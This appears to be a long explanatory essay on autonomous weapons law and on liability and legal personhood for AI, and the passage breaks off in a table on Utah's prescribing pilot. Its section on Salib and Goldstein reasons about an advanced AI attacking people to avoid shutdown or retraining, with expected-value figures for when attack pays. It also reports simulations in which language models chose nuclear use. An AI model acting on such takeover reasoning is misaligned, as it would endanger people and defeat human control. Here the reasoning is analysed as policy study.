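People are the most difficult targets because their legal status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to pick it up and fire. Some countries regard a white flag as surrender, and others only as a request to talk. Soldiers misread these signs too, but they can shout a warning or wait to see what the other person does.

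A commander also can't use a weapon's speed as an excuse for skipping precautions. The ICRC believes the law may require the commander to use a slower weapon if it would let someone intervene and spare civilians.

### Shootings with and without automation

The American Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both people on board. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the criteria for that classification were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they lacked the communications link they needed to check with other units.

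A day later, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his F-16. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile and readied the launchers. The system was in automatic mode and launched, even though the crew hadn't decided to fire.

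The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That trust might make sense under heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the Patriots had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, they would have raised about four false alarms for nine real missiles. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms can be false.

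The case of the USS *Vincennes* was almost the reverse. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a fighter jet's signal. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

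The navy's investigators concluded that the crew misread the data because they were stressed and expected an attack. The *Stark* had been attacked in the same waters 14 months earlier. The equipment gave the crew little help, because an operator had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

People approved the shot that hit the Tornado, so requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved it. They needed a second source of information that didn't depend on the computer's classification. The captain of the *Vincennes* already had correct information from the ship's computer, and an automatic check that blocked missiles against any climbing aircraft with a civilian signal might have saved the airliner. But an enemy could exploit such a check by imitating a civilian signal.

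### Ukraine, Libya and Gaza

The drones in Ukraine are good evidence that software can help a weapon reach a target a pilot has chosen, but much weaker evidence about how well software chooses targets, because a person usually chooses them.

The case people most often cite as an attack by a fully autonomous weapon happened in Libya in 2020. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and that such weapons could attack without a data link. The panel didn't establish that the drones had selected their own targets or killed anyone.

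Lavender, the best-known system used in Gaza, is software rather than a weapon. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that it rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 people. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the classifications were wrong. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently.

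If the officers' account is right, about 3,700 of those people were wrongly marked, and checking that someone was a man would have caught few of those errors. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons leaves out software that only advises people, so a treaty based on it wouldn't apply to Lavender. The ordinary laws of war still apply, and an officer can't comply with them by approving a target he or she has no time to verify.

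### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The armed forces must also test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from these reviews.

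The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require anyone to approve each strike. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the United States explained that the "appropriate" level of judgement can differ between weapons and situations. It also distinguished judgement from control. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it afterwards.

Flexibility makes sense, since a rule strict enough for a rifle would make a ship's missile defence useless. But a commander who approves every strike and one who releases 500 drones over a city for ten hours could both claim to have used an appropriate level of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording from 2012. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones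 abroad, or cover law enforcement.

### Meaningful human control and the Red Cross proposal

Many governments and campaigners prefer the standard of *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It requires people to have real control over the use of force, not only formal control. The officers who described Lavender, for example, had formal control but arguably not meaningful control.

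The standard is hard to define precisely. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, so it should hold its fire when they would have a reason to. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. These conditions explain what is wrong with a weapon that can't recognise surrender, but they are less useful to a commander deciding whether ten hours is too long to leave a weapon switched on.

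In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute recommended combining three kinds of measures: limits on the weapon, such as what it can target and how long it can run; limits on its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out; and ways for people to supervise it and intervene. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* adds that human input at earlier stages can't replace human control while the weapon is in use.

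The ICRC has built its proposal for a treaty on limits like these. The proposal is often called "two-tier" because it would ban some weapons and restrict the rest:

- **Banned:** weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly.
- **Restricted:** all other autonomous weapons, which could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. They would have limits on area, duration and number of strikes, could operate only where no civilians are present, and would need supervision or a way to deactivate themselves.

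Limits on how long a weapon can operate, what it can target and where it can be used would be easier to enforce than a general demand for meaningful control, because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a time limit. A weapon restricted to targets such as tanks could still kill the people inside them. The restriction to places without civilians is the hardest for an army defending a town to accept, and the army may use artillery instead, which can be worse for the people who remain.

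The ICRC compares its proposed ban on weapons that target people with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which greatly reduced the number of victims. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave that treaty because of the threat from Russia. The ICRC acknowledges that the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had deployed the weapons. That favours agreeing on a ban soon, before many armies depend on weapons that target people.

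### New American rules, and a dispute with a supplier

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), people would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft forbids using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It will become law only if both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it.

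These requirements are clearer than the word "appropriate", but they don't cover what a drone should do when it loses its radio link, for example through jamming, and nobody can stop it remotely. A sensible rule would require it to continue only towards a target that a person has already chosen, and otherwise to return or disarm itself. The testing requirement could also prove weak, because the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of the office responsible for it by two-thirds.

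Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to deploy drones faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operational by 1 October. The new command needs authorisation from Congress, though the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly, which will give senior officials more weapons to review. It should therefore expand testing and review as fast as production.

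A supplier may also want to limit how armed forces use its AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million. Early the next year, the Pentagon demanded permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, but offered to help improve it. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and early court rulings differed on whether to block the government's measures.

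The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a private company decide how a democratic country defends itself. But "all lawful uses" is a broad permission when the law doesn't settle how much human judgement a weapon needs, and a developer may know more than its customer about when a model fails. It would be better for Congress to set the limits and require developers to disclose the error rates they find.

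### What governments want

Governments discuss autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. One disagreement is whether a person must exercise control at the moment a weapon selects a target or can do so beforehand. A draft text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which each side could interpret in its own way. The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

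The review conference in November had to decide what to do next. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) summarises the main positions. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia said that existing law covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding agreement. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

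Other military powers have taken intermediate positions or joined the opponents. China has supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would change little. India voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Turkey would accept the expert group's report only on the understanding that it created no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript.

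Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the draft called on states only to "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Løvold, who is critical of it, thinks states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

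States agreed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way. Such a treaty could be stronger, but it wouldn't bind countries that refuse to join, which would probably include the ones with the most advanced weapons.

The United States and China may have reached a more limited understanding. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding may not cover a drone attack that sinks a patrol boat, even if that attack leads to major military action.

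### How autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict

Suppose one country's drone mistakes another country's patrol boat for an attacker and fires. If the boat's defences automatically fire back at the base that launched the drone, people on both sides could be dead before either government knows what happened. Each weapon might work as its designers intended, much like the trading programs in the flash crash of 2010. But nobody has the power to pause both sides of a battle the way an exchange can pause trading.

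Researchers have so far studied AI's effect on military escalation mainly through games. In a RAND war game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran simulated crises with language models in 2026, and in 95% of the games at least one model used a nuclear weapon. The models weren't controlling real weapons and may have treated the crises as fiction, so the figure doesn't predict how often they would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis, but it is still a reason not to let such a model choose a military response.

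One useful hard limit is to let a system destroy an incoming weapon but not attack whoever fired it. Shooting down a missile takes seconds, while a decision to retaliate can usually wait for a person. This limit would slow a military response slightly but give governments time to find out whether the first shot was a mistake.

### Deciding for each type of weapon

A fixed missile defence with only five seconds to respond should be able to fire without approval, because a person can't improve the decision in that time. People should decide when to turn on automatic firing and which parts of the sky it covers, and they should monitor it so that they can stop it. They should also turn it off when friendly or civilian aircraft greatly outnumber likely threats, unless an attack is imminent. If the system has a minute to respond, the crew should get independent information about the target, such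 as flight plans and data from another radar.

A drone can have some independence in a bounded area if it attacks only objects such as tanks and radars. For each mission, a commander should approve the area, the time limit and the maximum number of strikes after checking that civilians are unlikely to be there. When the radio link works, a pilot should choose the target, since this takes little time and lets the pilot check the target again before the strike. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the drone shouldn't choose one unless the commander has approved that area for independent strikes.

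A person should decide on each attack by a weapon that hunts people. A commander can't know in advance who will be surrendering or wounded when the weapon finds them, and no army has published evidence that software can recognise this as reliably as soldiers do. Such evidence would weaken the legal objection but wouldn't answer the objection that these weapons violate human dignity. The best argument against this requirement is that an outnumbered army whose communications are jammed may lose more of its own soldiers. It could still use drones that attack vehicles, and drones that continue towards someone a pilot has already identified as a lawful target.

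Nuclear launch should always require a person's approval. Waiting a few minutes may be harmful, but countries with missile submarines can retaliate even after an attack, and a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered it. The Senate's draft would keep the launch decision with people, but it doesn't ban AI from nuclear targeting. A leader with minutes to decide may have little to rely on except a computer's output. Officers like Petrov therefore need a way to check a warning without relying on the system that produced it.

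## Deciding who is legally responsible, and whether an AI system could be

When a system that acts alone causes harm, the law must decide who pays, whether or not anyone is morally to blame. The table starts with the arrangements that give the system the least legal status.

| Arrangement | Who pays for harm | What the system gets in law |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, if careless, or the maker, if the tool is defective | Nothing |
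| Agent | The person or firm it acts for | The power to commit that person or firm |
| Strict liability | The operator, even if careful | Nothing more |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, up to the policy's limit | Nothing more |
| Company run by software | The company, up to what it owns | Control of a company that can own property and sue |
| Full legal personhood | The system, up to what it owns | Property, contracts and lawsuits in its own name |

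Most AI systems are legally tools. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800.

A person who works for someone else is an agent, and the employer (the "principal") usually pays for the agent's mistakes at work. The principal must also honour deals that the agent appeared to have authority to make. If a company tells its purchasing software to spend at most $10,000 and the software orders $100,000 of chairs, the company may have to pay a seller who couldn't have known about the limit. A program can't be an agent in American law, because an agent must be a person, but courts can reach similar results by treating the program's acts as the company's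 own.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car must pay for injuries it causes, up to a limit, even if nobody did anything wrong. Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that there will be money to pay the injured person.

### Who answers for a driverless car in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only if a company agrees to take responsibility for how it drives. The company may be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must be in good financial standing.

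Suppose such a car is driving itself on a motorway and hits a motorcyclist. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat with careless driving, because the Act gives that person immunity for the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. The government can investigate the company, fine it or suspend its authorisation.

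Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer must compensate the motorcyclist whether or not anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software developer. The motorcyclist would struggle to prove a fault in the software, but an insurer with dozens of similar claims has a reason to hire engineers and can afford them.

This is a good model for other systems because the victim gets paid first and the companies argue afterwards. It also avoids making a passenger the "moral crumple zone". The immunity wouldn't have protected the safety driver in Tempe, though, because it doesn't cover someone whose job is to watch an unauthorised test car. In 2025, the government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

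### Contracts that nobody read

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ended a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by software. The dispute concerned 13 trades, not the seven in Chesterman's 2019 account.

Quoine ran the exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, which could no longer get prices from other exchanges. Offers on Quoine's exchange ran out. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given his software a fallback price so that it could keep running when there were no other offers. That price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, while the market rate was about 0.04.

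Two of Quoine's customers had borrowed ether. Quoine's software calculated from the strange prices that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them from B2C2, which had the best price available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and four of the five judges held that it had no right to.

The majority pointed out that both programs had worked exactly as their programmers intended. The customers had been wrong about how the exchange would behave, but not about the terms of the trades. Because B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, the majority, like the trial judge, considered what its programmer, Boonen, knew, but they also included anything he learned before the trade. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer,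 and whether he was trying to exploit that. He had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the contracts stood.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that any human trader who saw these trades would have recognised a fundamental mistake. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades because the mistake was easy to correct and nobody else had relied on them.

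The majority's rule gives traders certainty, and firms can set price limits to protect themselves from absurd prices. But the rule depends on the program being predictable. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, so knowing what its developer was thinking may do little to explain why it accepted a price. For such agents, Mance's approach of asking what the owner would have realised on seeing the deal looks more useful, if combined with a short deadline for objecting.

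*Quoine* is strong evidence against the argument that AI agents need legal independence to make contracts. In that case, programs made binding contracts for two firms, and nobody had to treat the programs as persons. Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths* that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States also validates contracts made by software. A supplier dealing with an agent mostly wants to know who will pay, so the name of a company with money is more useful than the name of the agent.

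### The European Parliament's electronic persons

Another argument for legal independence is that it could fill gaps in liability. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that if an agent does something nobody foresaw, the victim may be unable to show that any person was careless. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause.

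Chesterman objects that a carmaker could then tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. Suppose a delivery robot causes a $200,000 injury. If the robot has no money, suing it is pointless. If the law makes the robot's owner put $200,000 into an account for it, the owner is paying, and strict liability would achieve the same result without the account. Supporters of personhood partly accept this objection. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, quoted in Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), say that agents would need their own assets that a court could seize.

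The Parliament's resolution wasn't binding, and the idea soon lost support. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018. An expert group appointed by the Commission concluded in 2019 that devices didn't need legal personality, since people and companies could bear the liability. In 2020 the Parliament agreed, and asked instead that operators of high-risk AI be strictly liable and required to carry insurance. In 2022 the Commission proposed weaker rules that would have made carelessness easier to prove, but it withdrew them in 2025.

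The EU has a new product liability directive, which member states must apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove one. This closes much of the liability gap for people injured by a faulty system, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a bad trade.

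### Owners with too little to lose

The main objection to legal independence is that it can make accidents more likely. A company's owners normally have *limited liability*, so they can lose what they put into the company but not their other property. This encourages people to invest, but others bear any larger losses, as can happen when a trading firm loses more than its capital.

Suppose a precaution costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100,000 of harm on average (0.01 × $10 million), so it is worth buying. But an entity with only $1 million can't lose more than that. The precaution would save this entity only $10,000 on average (0.01 × $1 million), which is less than the $50,000 price, so the entity skips it. If the harm happens, it can't compensate the victims for the other $9 million.

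More generally, a precaution that costs c and reduces the chance of harm by Δp is worthwhile for the entity only if

Δp × min(A, H) > c,

where H is the harm and A is what the entity has to lose. Society would want the precaution whenever Δp × H > c. Economists call the difference the *judgment-proof problem*, because a court's judgment can't take money that isn't there. Here the entity needs more than $5 million at stake ($50,000 ÷ 0.01) before the precaution pays.

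Ordinary companies have this problem too, but the people who run them may also fear prison or losing their careers. AI Frontiers notes that companies respond to the law through these people, and suggests that an AI agent with its own goals might respond directly if it needed money or computing power to pursue them. That is possible, but nobody knows whether a fine would deter an AI agent as intended.

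Requiring capital or insurance can correct the incentive, depending on the details:

| Rule | What the precaution saves the entity | Does it spend the $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, and the entity has $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| $3 million of capital | $30,000 | No |
| $6 million of capital | $60,000 | Yes |
| $10 million of insurance, and the insurer checks for the precaution | $100,000 | Yes |
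| $10 million of insurance, and the insurer doesn't check | $0 | No |

With full insurance, a fair premium would be $200,000 without the precaution (2% of $10 million) and $100,000 with it. The entity therefore buys the precaution if doing so lowers its premium. If the insurer charges everyone the same, victims are compensated but the accident rate doesn't fall. A law that requires insurance should therefore let insurers inspect the system's records. Small firms could also meet an insurance requirement more easily than a capital requirement, since few of them could set aside $6 million.

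### Splitting the business, and sharing a model

Capital rules are easy to avoid when new entities cost almost nothing to create, argues Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Suppose the law requires $6 million in capital for a business of a certain size and proportionately less for smaller ones. The owner could divide the work among 12 entities with $500,000 each. Any one of them could still cause the $10 million harm, but the owner would lose only $500,000. The precaution would then save the owner only $5,000, so the owner would skip it. Zucca proposes adding together the liability of all entities under common control.

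He also points out that correlated failures undermine insurance when many entities run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 entities, each with a 1% annual chance of causing a $10 million harm. If the harms are independent, the insurer pays for about one a year, and annual premiums of $100,000 from each entity cover the expected payout. If the harms all come from a shared defect, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $1 billion at once.

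Solvency rules don't fully solve this. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years, so they don't have to hold enough to survive a shared defect that does damage once in 300 years. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a year has little reason to pay to prevent the damage.

Zucca concludes that the model's developer should be liable for harm from the model's defects and should hold capital to pay for it. Issuers of securities backed by bundles of loans must keep at least 5% of the risk, but a similar rule would be much too weak for AI. If the developer bore 5% of the $9 million that the entity with $1 million can't pay, reducing the chance of harm by one percentage point would save the developer only $4,500. If it bore the whole $9 million, it would save $90,000, enough to justify the $50,000 precaution.

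This is a strong argument for looking beyond whoever runs the system when assigning liability. Developers would reply that they can't control how thousands of customers use a model. That is a fair reason to limit their liability to defects in the model itself, though courts may then find it difficult to tell whether a defect or bad instructions caused the harm.

### Bayern's company without members

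The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that an AI system might already be able to get most of the benefits of personhood in the United States. His route uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write many of its rules themselves:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to doing whatever a particular program decides.
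3. She transfers money and the program to the company.
4. She resigns, leaving a company that has no members and follows the program's decisions.

The program isn't a legal person, but the company is, so the program can in effect own property and make contracts through it.

The last step is the weak one because in Delaware, an LLC that loses its last member dissolves unless someone takes that member's place, normally within 90 days. Bayern relied on states such as New York, where he thought the operating agreement could extend the deadline indefinitely, and on a variation in which two LLCs are each other's only member. Critics such as Matthew Scherer replied that courts wouldn't read the statutes this way. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because the state's procedures require "human touches", according to Government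 Technology.

Nobody appears to have tested this route in court. A company without members would also have trouble with ordinary business, since banks usually want to identify the people who control a company before they open an account. The law in a few states might allow the arrangement, but it would be a risky way to own anything valuable.

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, fears that such companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. Brensing thinks laws that require companies to disclose their owners have partly addressed this concern. Such laws now address it much less in the United States, because the Treasury exempted American companies from its disclosure rule in March 2025.

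Bayern's last step is also unnecessary for most purposes. The founder could stay on as the only member of an ordinary LLC, let the program run the business and still risk only the money she put in, although a court might make her pay more if she used the company for fraud. The San Francisco shop described in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) didn't need a new kind of company. An AI agent called Luna has managed it since April 2026, setting prices and hiring staff.

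### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated, may create such a company anyway. Under the plan described in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), an AI agent would manage the day-to-day business of an "artificial intelligence company", which could own property and sue in its own name. Its single member would have to keep it adequately capitalised, but wouldn't otherwise be liable for its debts unless the member used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The companies could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, and not in banking.

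John Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a registered company gives victims a clear target to sue, and that without one the activity will move offshore. Both have an interest in the plan. Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies.

The draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), contains some useful safeguards. An applicant must prove that both it and the AI company will be adequately capitalised, and must swear that it can shut the agent down. It must also explain how it would meet its obligations to trading partners if the state stopped the trial. Consumer protection and criminal law would still apply.

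But the draft bill accepts only organisations as applicants, so an individual who wanted to take part would have to put a second company, probably also with limited liability, between themselves and the AI company. The AI company must tell its trading partners that it is part of a trial. Suppliers can then ask for payment in advance, but a pedestrian hit by the company's delivery robot has no chance to protect themselves beforehand, so their compensation depends on how much capital counts as adequate. Quinn reports that the bill would also exempt many of the trial's records from Delaware's freedom of information law, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge the results.

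The lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the attraction for businesses is protection from liability. An ordinary LLC already provides that protection, which is a reason for caution. A pilot program would be more informative if the state required insurance against injuries to strangers and published the claims.

The bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature. In October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

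### Giving AI systems a stake in peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different kind of argument, which concerns future AI systems powerful enough to threaten people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an advanced system has goals that conflict with people's, and people may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like.
2. The system then has a reason to attack first. People who realise this have a reason to shut it down first, even if both sides would do better at peace.
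3. If the system can own property and enforce contracts, both sides can profit from trade, so both have something to lose from a conflict.

Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of giving the system control, which would be worth 100 to it, and a failed attack leaves it with nothing. Attacking is then worth 20 on average. If people can take whatever the system earns, peace may be worth only 5 to it, so it attacks. Letting it keep its earnings may raise the value of peace to 30, so it doesn't attack.

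The argument fails if the system becomes strong enough. At a 50% chance of success, attacking is worth 50, and the same rights no longer prevent an attack. Salib and Goldstein can answer that trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does comparatively well, but the gain from trade can still be much smaller than the gain from taking everything.

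The rights might also make an attack more likely to succeed, since a system with property can buy computing power and influence. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any rights for AI would gradually lead to people losing control. They want a law requiring human beings to control AI systems. Property rights don't inevitably lead to other rights, since companies can own factories but can't vote in elections. The risk from accumulated wealth is harder to dismiss, because people control a company's wealth but might not control an AI system's.

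Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for AI systems with fundamental rights, provided the switch only suspended them and someone regularly reviewed the decision. This would preserve some safety, but it would also weaken Salib and Goldstein's bargain, because a system that expects people to suspend it has less to gain from peace.

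People could test the bargain more cautiously by holding money in trust for purposes the system chooses. Many American states already let owners leave money in trust for a pet, with a person to enforce the terms. The system would have to rely on the honesty of the person enforcing its trust, so its stake would be less secure than property of its own, but people could end the experiment without taking away a legal person's rights.

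Salib and Goldstein make the best argument for legal independence, because they explain what giving an AI system its own legal standing could achieve that holding its owner liable couldn't. The argument doesn't apply to a trading program or a driverless taxi, because neither would attack anyone to protect its earnings.

### American states that have ruled out personhood

Four American states had banned legal personhood for AI by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. The earlier bans weren't mainly about AI. Idaho's also covers animals and the environment, and the California Law Review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Utah's extends to plants and the weather. Tennessee's law excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State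 AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

Legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' powers. The case was still pending in June.

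The bans have little immediate effect, because AI systems were not already legal persons. Their main purpose is to stop judges from granting them that status. The bans also don't address whether software may run a company, which is already a legal person, so they don't solve the problem of owners with too little to lose.

The Regulatory Review's essay criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new evidence about AI consciousness. A legislature can repeal the laws, so the essay overstates the problem when it claims they close the question permanently, but a review date would be easy to add. Declaring that AI can't be conscious adds nothing to a ban meant to keep companies liable. A bill planned in Kentucky addresses liability more directly. According to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, it would deny AI personhood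 and also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

### Whether acting alone ever requires legal standing

An AI system can operate independently without legal status of its own, as long as someone who can pay is legally responsible for it. Letting a self-driving taxi own property would not improve its braking, and a trading program needs only a firm that will honour its trades.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a system has no owner. A program might keep running after the company that launched it has closed, or escape its owner's control. Brensing considers this a reason to develop limited legal personhood, and proposes AI-run companies inside holding companies that people control and that are ultimately liable. But if the holding company pays all the damages, the AI's company adds little except clearer accounts. If it doesn't, victims again depend on whatever the AI's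 company owns.

Maritime law offers a more modest solution. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for a collision, even if the owner never appears. A similar power over the servers and accounts that an abandoned program uses would help its victims without letting the program own property or sue anyone. Neither this power nor legal personhood would let a court seize money held in cryptocurrency that only the program could unlock.

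Operators should be required to carry insurance that covers an AI system until someone shuts it down, even if the operator goes bankrupt first. Before a system acts alone, an assessor should be able to name who will pay for its mistakes, and should compare their capital and insurance with the largest plausible loss. If the operator can cover only $1 million of a $10 million harm, it should buy more insurance or run the system on a smaller scale.

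## Granting independence in stages and withdrawing it

A regulator can limit the harm a new AI system does by granting it independence in stages. At first, a person approves every action. If the results are good, the regulator lets people review actions afterwards, and later review only a sample of them. If something goes wrong, the regulator can move the system back a stage or stop it.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

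In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without an office visit. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months. It isn't an endorsement of the product, and all other laws still apply. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

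| Stage | Patients | What the doctor does | Form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Prior approval |
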